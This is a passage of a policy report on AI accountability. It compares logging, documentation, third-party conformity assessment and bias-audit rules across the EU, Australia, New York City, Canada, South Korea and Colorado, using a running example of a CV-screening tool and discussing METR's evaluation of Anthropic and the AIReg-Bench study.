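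Keeping a random 1% of conversations would reduce the chatbot's logs to 10 GB a day. That sample would contain a million conversations a day, which is plenty for estimating error rates. But if a user later complained about a particular conversation, there would be a 99% chance that the company had deleted it. The CV tool's developer does not need to discard records in this way.

### Conflicts with privacy law

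A log detailed enough to explain a decision about someone also contains personal data about them. EU data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data when they no longer need it, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that this law continues to apply to data processed under the AI Act. Replacing names with reference codes limits the damage if a log leaks, but data protection law still applies because the employer can work out who each person is.

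The reference is also useful only while the CV exists. If the Munich employer kept its log for two years but deleted rejected applicants' CVs after six months, it could tell an applicant who complained later what she scored, but it couldn't score her CV again. It could instead keep only the facts the model used, such as her degree and years of experience. These reveal less than a full CV and would still let the employer repeat the scoring, unless the model reads the whole text.

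In Australia, the OAIC noted that the guardrails overlap with existing duties to keep personal information accurate and secure. The Privacy Act also requires organisations to destroy or de-identify personal information they no longer need, unless another law requires them to keep it. Without a retention period in guardrail 9, a cautious employer could not have known whether it had to keep an old log or had to destroy or de-identify it.

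Tests for bias create the hardest conflict. Under Article 4a of the AI Act, a company that uses sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for bias must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must not let other parties access the data. Read literally, this rule would stop an outside assessor from examining the data behind a test for bias between ethnic groups.

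The company can at least keep a record of how many qualified people it tested from each group and how many of them the tool wrongly rejected. With those four totals, anyone can recalculate the gap and its margin of error, but they can't check whether the company put people in the right groups. The company could solve this by rerunning the test in front of the assessor before deleting the data, and showing only the totals.

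Deletion also makes updates harder to test. If the company no longer knew which applicants belonged to an ethnic group, it couldn't compare how two versions treat those same people, and would have to collect the information again from new applicants.

### Conflicts with trade secrets

Annex IV requires a provider to describe its key design choices, what the system optimises for and how much its parameters matter. A competitor would find this very useful. The Australian department took account of trade secrets in guardrail 8, which covers the information developers give to deployers, but didn't mention them in guardrail 9, although assessors would see more than deployers. A statute would have had to bind authorities and assessors to secrecy, because developers would otherwise have had good reason to write as vaguely as the law allowed.

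Most people who need information about the CV tool don't need its secrets. The Munich applicant needs her score, the threshold and the effect of her degree. Her employer needs the error rates and the known limitations. Details of the training are mainly useful to assessors and authorities. The Melbourne company might fairly refuse to publish its full scoring formula, partly because applicants could then tailor their CVs to it. That doesn't justify hiding an applicant's own score from her.

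Under the July 2026 amendments, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce discrimination law, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. Such a body could therefore read the test report on version 3.2.1 even if the Melbourne company refused to show it to the applicant. In its own investigations, the AI Office must take account of business secrets when it gives a company access to its file, but it may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

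### Records that don't describe the system

Article 11 requires technical documentation "drawn up in such a way as to demonstrate" that the system complies, which encourages companies to write it as an argument. A compliance officer could fill in every point in Annex IV from a template, or ask a chatbot to do it, without talking to the engineers. The file would look thorough but might not match the system the company built.

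This can happen even if nobody lies. Suppose the Melbourne company writes in good faith that a recruiter reviews every rejection. The Munich employer's log for March shows that recruiters confirmed 1,500 rejections but opened the CV for only 90. The company described the oversight it had designed, which busy recruiters rarely carried out. An assessor who saw only the file would conclude that the oversight worked. This is another reason to require both kinds of record, and to log what reviewers do as well as what they decide.

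Selective reporting is a further risk. Annex IV requires "all test reports", so a provider that tested ten versions before one passed should have ten reports in its file. Guardrail 9 refers only to "testing methodology and results", which a company might satisfy with only the last report. It also helps if the testing software writes the results straight into the file, with the time and version, so that nobody has to copy them by hand or decide later which to include.

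Logs are harder to write for effect, but the company under investigation usually controls them and could alter them. A common protection is to give every entry a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, and to include that code in the next entry. If someone later changed the score in entry M-48213, its fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in the following entry. A determined company could recalculate the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. A match with the outsider's copy would show that nobody had changed the earlier entries since it was sent, but not that the system recorded the right score in the first place. Neither Article 12 nor guardrail 9 requires this kind of protection.

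The AI Office can fine companies that answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The threat of a fine should discourage fraud, but it does little about errors that nobody involved has noticed.

A company can find such errors by testing its own records. Once a year, the Melbourne company and an employer could pick 59 log entries at random. They could try to trace each one to a stored version, a CV and a test report, then score the CV again. If at least 5% of all entries were untraceable, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

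## Having an outside party check compliance

So far, everyone who has tested, monitored or documented the Melbourne company's CV-screening tool has worked for the company or for one of its customers. Guardrail 10 would have added a formal check, called a conformity assessment, before the company could put the tool on the market.

The Australian Government did not decide whether the developer, a third party or a public body would carry out the assessment. The text also sets no interval for the periodic repeats and has no rule on the assessor's independence. It makes no provision for failure, and an organisation receives its certificate once the assessment is "completed". Read literally, the text would allow a company to assess its own tool, find faults and still advertise a certificate. A statute would have had to require a pass, and require the certificate to show clearly who did the assessment.

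### When the EU requires an outside assessor

Article 43 of the AI Act has two main procedures for checking compliance. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider itself verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows the system complies, and that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

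Under Annex VII, a notified body (an organisation that an EU country has authorised to carry out conformity assessments) examines the quality management system and the documentation. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate.

| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Listed uses in seven of the eight areas, including recruitment, credit and education | Internal control |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider chooses |
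| Biometrics in all other cases | Notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, normally with a notified body |

For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

The CV-screening tool needs only internal control, so nobody outside the Melbourne company has to read its documentation before the Munich employer starts screening applicants with it, although an authority can demand the documentation later. The legislators limited outside assessment at first because professional certifiers had experience of product safety but little of risks such as discrimination. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other seven areas without a new law, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

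Internal control has some value, because somebody at the company must sign the declaration and the company is then legally responsible for what it declares. But the people who chose the tests and limits also decide whether the tool has passed, usually with a release date approaching. An outsider is more likely to ask why the test set contained only 14 people with foreign degrees.

An EU provider that uses internal control also only has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. The periodic reassessments in guardrail 10 would have helped catch drift.

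### Standards and assessors that aren't ready

An assessor needs clear criteria, but the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a system that rejects 12% of qualified applicants meets that requirement. Harmonised standards are meant to narrow such disagreements. These are European standards, and once the EU has cited them, a system that follows them is presumed to comply.

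These standards are late. Besides those on accuracy and logging, there is a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, which went out for public comment in October 2025. For biometrics, the delay makes outside assessors more important, because providers can't choose internal control until there are standards for them to apply. (The Commission could adopt its own "common specifications" as a substitute.)

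Assessors have been slow to appear as well. EU countries have been able to designate notified bodies under the Act since August 2025. A candidate applies to its national authority, which checks its independence, expertise and ability to keep secrets. The Commission and other EU countries then have time to object. Delays in designating these bodies were another of the Commission's reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

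After the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, there were too few notified bodies to examine all the devices already on sale, and in 2023 it had to extend the deadlines by several years. If the Commission required outside assessment for recruitment, credit and education too soon, it would probably cause long queues or hurried assessments.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites research arguing that AI vendors influence the bodies that write the standards. That influence matters because a company that follows a lenient standard would get the same presumption of compliance as one that follows a strict standard.

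### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 on how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

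The certificate is evidence that the company has a working process. That would help the Melbourne company with its first check under Annex VI, and it gives an employer some reason to expect the company to deal with complaints.

The certificate is not evidence about the CV tool, because the auditor doesn't measure how many qualified applicants the tool rejects. A company with excellent procedures can still sell a poor product. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it can leave out some of the standard's controls if it justifies doing so. An employer should therefore ask to see the scope and the list of excluded controls as well as the certificate.

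Following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The standard was written to help organisations anywhere manage their own objectives and risks, whereas the Act's quality management rules are meant to ensure that products comply with the law. The European standards bodies are therefore drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286.

### An assessment from start to finish

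After the complaint in Munich, the Melbourne company decides to hire an independent assessor for the next version of its tool, 3.3, although no law requires it to.

The company and the assessor first agree on the scope. The assessor will examine version 3.3 as a tool for shortlisting office workers in Australia and Germany, from CVs in English or German, with cut-offs between 60 and 70. A company can easily get a good result by narrowing the scope, since an assessor who looks only at English CVs won't find faults in how the tool reads German ones. Burnat and Davidson note that companies can negotiate the data, the metrics and even the right to publish. The certificate should therefore state what the assessor did not examine.

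The assessor then reads the technical documentation and compares it with records kept for other purposes, such as employers' logs. They ask how the company decided which applicants were qualified, because how to define the outcome was also the most important question for Epic's sepsis model. They also look for missing tests, including the obvious one of whether the shortage of people with foreign degrees affects the system's results.

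The assessor then collects applications that the company has never seen and uses them to retest the tool independently. They come from 600 qualified people, half with foreign degrees and half with German or Australian ones. The tool wrongly rejects 54 of the 300 people with foreign degrees (18%) and 30 of the other 300 (10%). The gap is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 to 13.5. Under the company's own rule, the whole interval must lie below 5 points, so version 3.3 fails.

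The assessor writes up the findings in order of seriousness. The gap is a major finding, so the company must correct it before it can get a certificate. Two unsigned test reports are a minor finding. The assessor explains what is wrong but shouldn't design the fix, because they would then be assessing their own work.

The company corrects how the model scores foreign degrees. The assessor tests the new version on a different 1,200 people, and it wrongly rejects 66 of 600 people with foreign degrees and 60 of 600 others. The gap is 1 point and the interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5, so the tool passes.

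The certificate names the exact version, purpose, languages and range of cut-offs, and it also needs an expiry date. Certificates from EU notified bodies last up to four years for listed uses and up to five for regulated products, and the notified body must audit the provider periodically during that time. A company that retrained its tool every three months would release 16 versions in four years, so its certificate would soon cover an outdated version unless the assessor had also approved a plan for the updates.

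### Documents, queries and internal access

How much an assessor can find out depends largely on what the company lets them see.

| Access | What it lets an assessor check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the tests, data and limits on paper meet the law | Whether the paper matches the tool, and tests that nobody recorded |
| Queries to the system | How the tool scores CVs that the assessor chooses | Why it gives those scores, and faults that affect CVs they didn't try |
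| Full internal access | Training data, code, discarded tests and what staff know | Faults that nobody has looked for, and how employers use the tool |

An assessor who can query the system can repeat the company's check on the Munich applicant's degree on a larger scale. They might submit 500 CVs twice, once with a German degree and once with an equivalent foreign one. If the score falls by an average of 6 points, the degree caused the fall, regardless of what the company wrote in its documentation. To make sure the company isn't showing them a specially prepared version of the system, they can submit the CVs through an ordinary employer's account.

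Rare faults are hard to find through queries alone. If a fault affects one CV in 1,000, an assessor who submits 1,000 randomly chosen CVs has about a 63% chance of encountering it at least once, and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, the assessor may not recognise one odd score as a fault. With access to the code and the training data, they could look for the cause directly. Burnat and Davidson cite research which found that queries alone are not enough to rigorously audit the most advanced models.

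Annex VII gives a notified body access in stages. The body starts with the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training and test data. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. That order protects trade secrets, but it means an assessor has to suspect a problem before examining the model. Under Annex VI, no outsider gets this access before release.

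Burnat and Davidson use a mathematical model to show why access matters. A vendor decides how much effort to put into preventing harm, a customer decides how closely to monitor the product, and a regulator can penalise the vendor only with evidence. The vendor therefore does no more than produce the documents that customers insist on. Customers who would find it expensive to switch supplier have little reason to look for problems they could do little about. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance".

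In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor makes no effort:

- With customers locked in and no independent audits, the vendor reduces the chance of harm to 37%.
- If customers can switch more easily, it falls to 27%.
- If the regulator also has strong audit rights, it falls to zero.

Audit rights account for most of the vendor's effort in this example. With the example's other values, the vendor's effort when customers don't monitor at all is 0.18 + Δ, where Δ is the extra exposure to enforcement that audits create. Preventing all harm takes an effort of 0.6, so a Δ of about 0.42 would be enough, even for locked-in customers. The example uses a Δ of 1. These values are invented and the real ones are unknown, so the model supports the argument that vendors do more when outsiders can obtain evidence, but it can't predict how much more.

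### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators with deep access can learn a lot, but little of it may reach the public, as a recent case shows. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This risk assessment was voluntary and did not check compliance with a law, but Australia's planned requirement for independent evaluation could lead to similar work.

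Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described METR's access as "employee-like". Six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

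METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

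The most useful result of this access may have been a comparison between the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report. The public version, published in August, stated that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

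A company's conclusion about its risks can depend on whether its models have crossed a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little basis for that judgement.

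Readers of METR's own assessment face a similar problem. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. But readers still can't check those conclusions, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

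A UK parliamentary committee tried to get the full report, but Anthropic declined to provide it, again because of the risk of helping competitors. On 4 December the committee's chair asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He argued that a reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee doing essential scrutiny.

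Byrne's distinction would be a sensible basis for a law. A developer may have good reasons to keep technical details from competitors, but those reasons apply much less to a regulator bound to secrecy. Australia's new regulator could receive every evaluation in full, and the public could get a redacted version that describes what was removed. Press accounts of the Australian plan don't mention such a rule.

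### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has tried compulsory outside audits on many more companies. Its Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, which include software much like the Melbourne company's. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool in the city unless it has had a bias audit and the employer has given the required notices. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

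The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses a tool. The audit compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Its main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 24% of women and 30% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. US employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate possible discrimination, but doesn't prove it. In the earlier monitoring example, where the tool came to shortlist 27.5% of group A and 15% of group B, the ratio would be about 0.55.

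The ratio can mislead when either group is small. If the 24% came from 100 women and the 30% from 800 men, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.56 to 1.15. The ratio can also mislead when the tool selects most people. A tool that selects 90% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.89, well above the rule of thumb, but it rejects women twice as often as men.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The city relied on publicity to push employers towards fairer tools, because applicants could avoid employers with biased ones and those employers would risk claims under federal discrimination law.

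### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how this worked a few months after enforcement began, using 155 Cornell University students as job seekers. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of those that had hired Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes.

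| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, and only 11 had posted both documents. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so other industries may differ. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to applicants.

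The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law didn't apply, or commissioned an audit and not published it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so the researchers could count the employers that complied but not those that failed to. They call this situation "null compliance".

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer in New York had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began, and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it.

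The incentives make this result unsurprising. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but the city may never notice. A lawyer might well advise against publishing. The reports also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups made up less than 2% of the data, which the city's rules allow. Many of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

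An auditor could send every result straight to the regulator, whether or not the employer publishes it. That would remove most of what the employer gains by withholding results, and it would give researchers a complete set to study.

### Who decides that a tool is covered

A tool falls under Local Law 144 only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers using the same software can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, depending on how they describe their own hiring.

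Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. *Null Compliance* reports that 23 of the 26 employers who replied to its researchers said it didn't. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, employers can properly say they aren't covered if human managers play the main part in the employment decision. The firm adds that bills before the state legislature would close this loophole.

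An employer's claim that its recruiters are in charge can be weak. The Munich recruiters, for example, confirmed 1,500 rejections but opened only 90 of the CVs. In New York, an employer with that record could have made the same claim to the city, and nobody outside the company would have seen the log.

The EU's test of intended purpose is harder for an individual employer to get around. New York could at least have asked every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses such tools and, if so, why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. The city would then have known how many employers it should have heard from.

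### What the city did with its powers

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Enforcement was meant to rely on complaints, but the Comptroller's staff found it hard to make one. When they called the city's public hotline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of their test calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

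The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. None has been proved, but the difference suggests that the department's reviewers missed a lot. The reviewers hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

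All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so they had made some effort to comply. Neither the department's review nor the Comptroller's covers employers that published nothing.

The sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows such investigations but the department rarely conducts them. The department blamed a shortage of resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. However, it relies on complaints that few people can make, so it would be unlikely to see much evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

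It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more technical help, including demonstrations of the tools. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

The department now has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a data analysis unit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect tougher enforcement and to list the hiring tools they use. But law firms have an interest in warning their clients, and most of the initiatives WilmerHale describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. It is too early to tell whether enforcement of Local Law 144 will improve much.

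### Who pays the auditor

In New York, the employer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome, but it still has an interest in being hired again. An employer who dislikes one auditor's result can also try another. EU notified bodies also depend on fees from the companies they assess. The Act forbids them to have an economic interest in a system they assess or to advise its provider, and a provider must declare that it hasn't applied to another notified body at the same time.

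METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but used computing tokens that the company supplied for free. METR's website lists several large AI companies that have given it access and tokens. Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is some evidence of independence. In May 2026 it found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had a small sample and vague questions (METR 2026). But an evaluator needs the company's permission to do further assessments, and this can influence it even if the company doesn't pay it.

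Research on pollution offers a possible remedy. *Null Compliance* cites studies that found factories and the auditors they hired had reported false data. In one of them, a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. A regulator could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and choosing the assessor itself. It would need enough qualified assessors, and a CV tool is harder to recheck than a factory's emissions.

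### Language models as assessors

If there are too few qualified people, AI might review some of the documentation. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act in *AIReg-Bench*. Because real technical documentation is rarely public, they had a model write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, including tools for hiring and credit scoring. They meant a third of the excerpts to show compliance and the rest to show a violation. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act, including those on risk management, logging and accuracy.

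Three people with legal training read each excerpt and rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten language models then did the same, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the median human rating using a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

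| Model | Weighted kappa | Average rating compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.07 lower |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.46 higher |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.74 higher |

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.863. Its ratings were within one point of theirs for 113 of the 120 excerpts. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

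Some of the models gave ratings that were too high, which is a more dangerous error in an assessor than rating too low. o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and 2% lower. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its overrating but made its ratings less accurate on the other measures.

The experts didn't always agree either. For one excerpt on credit scoring, two of them gave the highest rating and the third gave the lowest. Their overall agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers consider too low for strong conclusions. Two reviewers, one consistently strict and one consistently lenient, accounted for much of the difference. An applicant for a certificate could therefore pass with one human assessor and fail with another, which is a further reason for detailed standards.

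AIReg-Bench tests only how well language models assess documents. A correct rating doesn't show whether the file describes the real system or whether the company left out failed tests. A developer could also run the same model on its own file and rewrite the text until the rating rose, without changing the system. Regulators could reasonably use language models to choose which files people read first, as long as people also read a random sample of the files the models rated highly.

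## How other countries set the same duties

Suppose the Melbourne company also wants to sell its CV-screening tool in Toronto, Seoul, Denver and Shanghai. Canada never passed its law on high-risk AI. South Korea has one in force but has put off nearly all enforcement. Colorado replaced its law before enforcing it, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. China's most detailed duties cover generative AI services offered to the public, such as chatbots, so they probably wouldn't apply to the tool.

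### Canada: the lapsed bill behind the Australian paper

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, as part of a larger bill that also rewrote privacy law, and proposed long amendments in November 2023. The prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025 ended all unfinished government bills, including this one, so AIDA imposes no duties.

AIDA would have applied to businesses that develop "high-impact" systems, put them on the market or manage their operation. The amendments listed seven classes of these systems, including those used in employment decisions, so the CV tool would have been covered. Before release, the company would have had to assess the possible harm and bias, reduce the risks, and test whether its measures worked. It would then have had to monitor the system and keep records, which the government could have demanded to see.

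Nobody outside the company would have had to examine the system before sale. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules, the minister could have ordered it to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense. The maximum fine for breaching these duties would have been C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For the most serious offences, it would have been C$25 million or 5%.

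The Department of Industry, Science and Resources named AIDA and the EU's AI Act as the two main models for the guardrails. Besides the definition of a general-purpose model and the outline of a separate AI statute, it took these elements from Canada:

- the contents of the accountability process in guardrail 1, such as data and risk policies, reporting lines and staff training;
- part of guardrail 8, which resembles AIDA's duty to share "model cards", short documents that describe a model's intended use, data and performance;
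- the "best efforts" standard in guardrail 6 for making AI-generated content detectable.

For monitoring, record-keeping and reassessment after a change, the department cited the EU instead. AIDA's lapse therefore removed little of the legal basis for compulsory testing, monitoring and record-keeping, but it weakened the argument that Australia was joining an international trend. Two weeks later, President Trump revoked the US executive order on AI, which left only the EU model.

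The department could also usefully have borrowed the requirement in Canada's draft that companies test whether their safeguards work. Guardrail 2 has organisations monitor this, but doesn't require a test before release. For the CV tool, such a test would check whether recruiters who review applicants just below the cut-off put the qualified ones through.

### South Korea: a law in force with its penalties on hold

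South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with an enforcement decree and several sub-rules. Yoo (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex, calls the country the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to adopt a comprehensive AI regime.

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. It has separate rules for generative AI, for the most capable ("high-performance") models and for "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and would then have to meet both sets of rules.

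Recruitment is among the high-impact fields. A company decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm its decision. This would have helped Australian companies with borderline systems, because they had no way to get an official ruling under the guardrails. Whether a person takes part in the final decision is also a factor in the ministry's guidelines, so the Melbourne company might argue that a recruiter's review means its tool is not high-impact, although the same argument fails in the EU.

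If the tool is high-impact, the company must:

- draw up and carry out a risk management plan;
- be able to explain the tool's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as is technically possible;
- protect users and arrange human oversight;
- keep documents showing that it has done these things, for five years under the decree.

The act doesn't require any particular test, metric or threshold for high-impact systems. Companies should try to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and to obtain certification from an outside body, but neither is a firm duty. Public agencies must give preference to products that have had an impact assessment, which gives companies that sell to government a reason to do one.

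The rules are firmer for the most capable models. The decree sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and adds other criteria. Developers of models above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and submit the results to the ministry.

A Seoul employer that only uses the tool in its own hiring is probably a "user" under the Korean act, with no duties. The EU and Australian texts would treat that employer as a deployer. Only the employer sees how its recruiters treat the shortlist, so the Korean act leaves out the organisation best placed to monitor the human part of the system.

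South Korea caps fines at 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, and its authorities prefer to order corrections first, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. New York City could charge one employer about as much for two weeks without a bias audit. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists ignoring a corrective order, refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a domestic representative among the breaches that lead to a fine. So a company without a risk management plan would normally be fined only if it had also disobeyed an order to write one.

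The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is deferring even these fines, along with investigations, for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The deferral will end in January 2027 at the earliest. In its notice on the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the government promised to spend the time helping companies comply.

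IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the decree neutralises the act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes official documents in which the ministry aims for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The criticism seems fair for now. If only fines were deferred, officials could still find out who complies. Because investigations are deferred too, the law will be in force for a year without producing much evidence of how its duties work.

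### Colorado: documentation without a duty to test

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems, and deployers had to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments.

The act never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and a federal lawsuit followed. Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to worries about overregulation, reinforced by the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the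 EU's own delay.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions on employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. A tool that scores or ranks applicants materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This standard is harder to avoid than New York City's rule.

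Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists risk management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care as the main duties that Colorado removed. The state also removed the duty to report discovered discrimination to the attorney general. The remaining duties mostly concern information and records.

The Melbourne company would have to tell its Denver customers the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and how to monitor it, and notify them of material updates. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the tool's role and how to ask for more information, including the tool's version number. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

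Both companies must keep records for at least three years, and the law gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples. The EU's rule on logs doesn't expressly mention the version, and the lack of that detail could have defeated the Munich applicant's complaint. Colorado also defines human review strictly. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output, so confirming a rejection without opening the CV would not count as human review.

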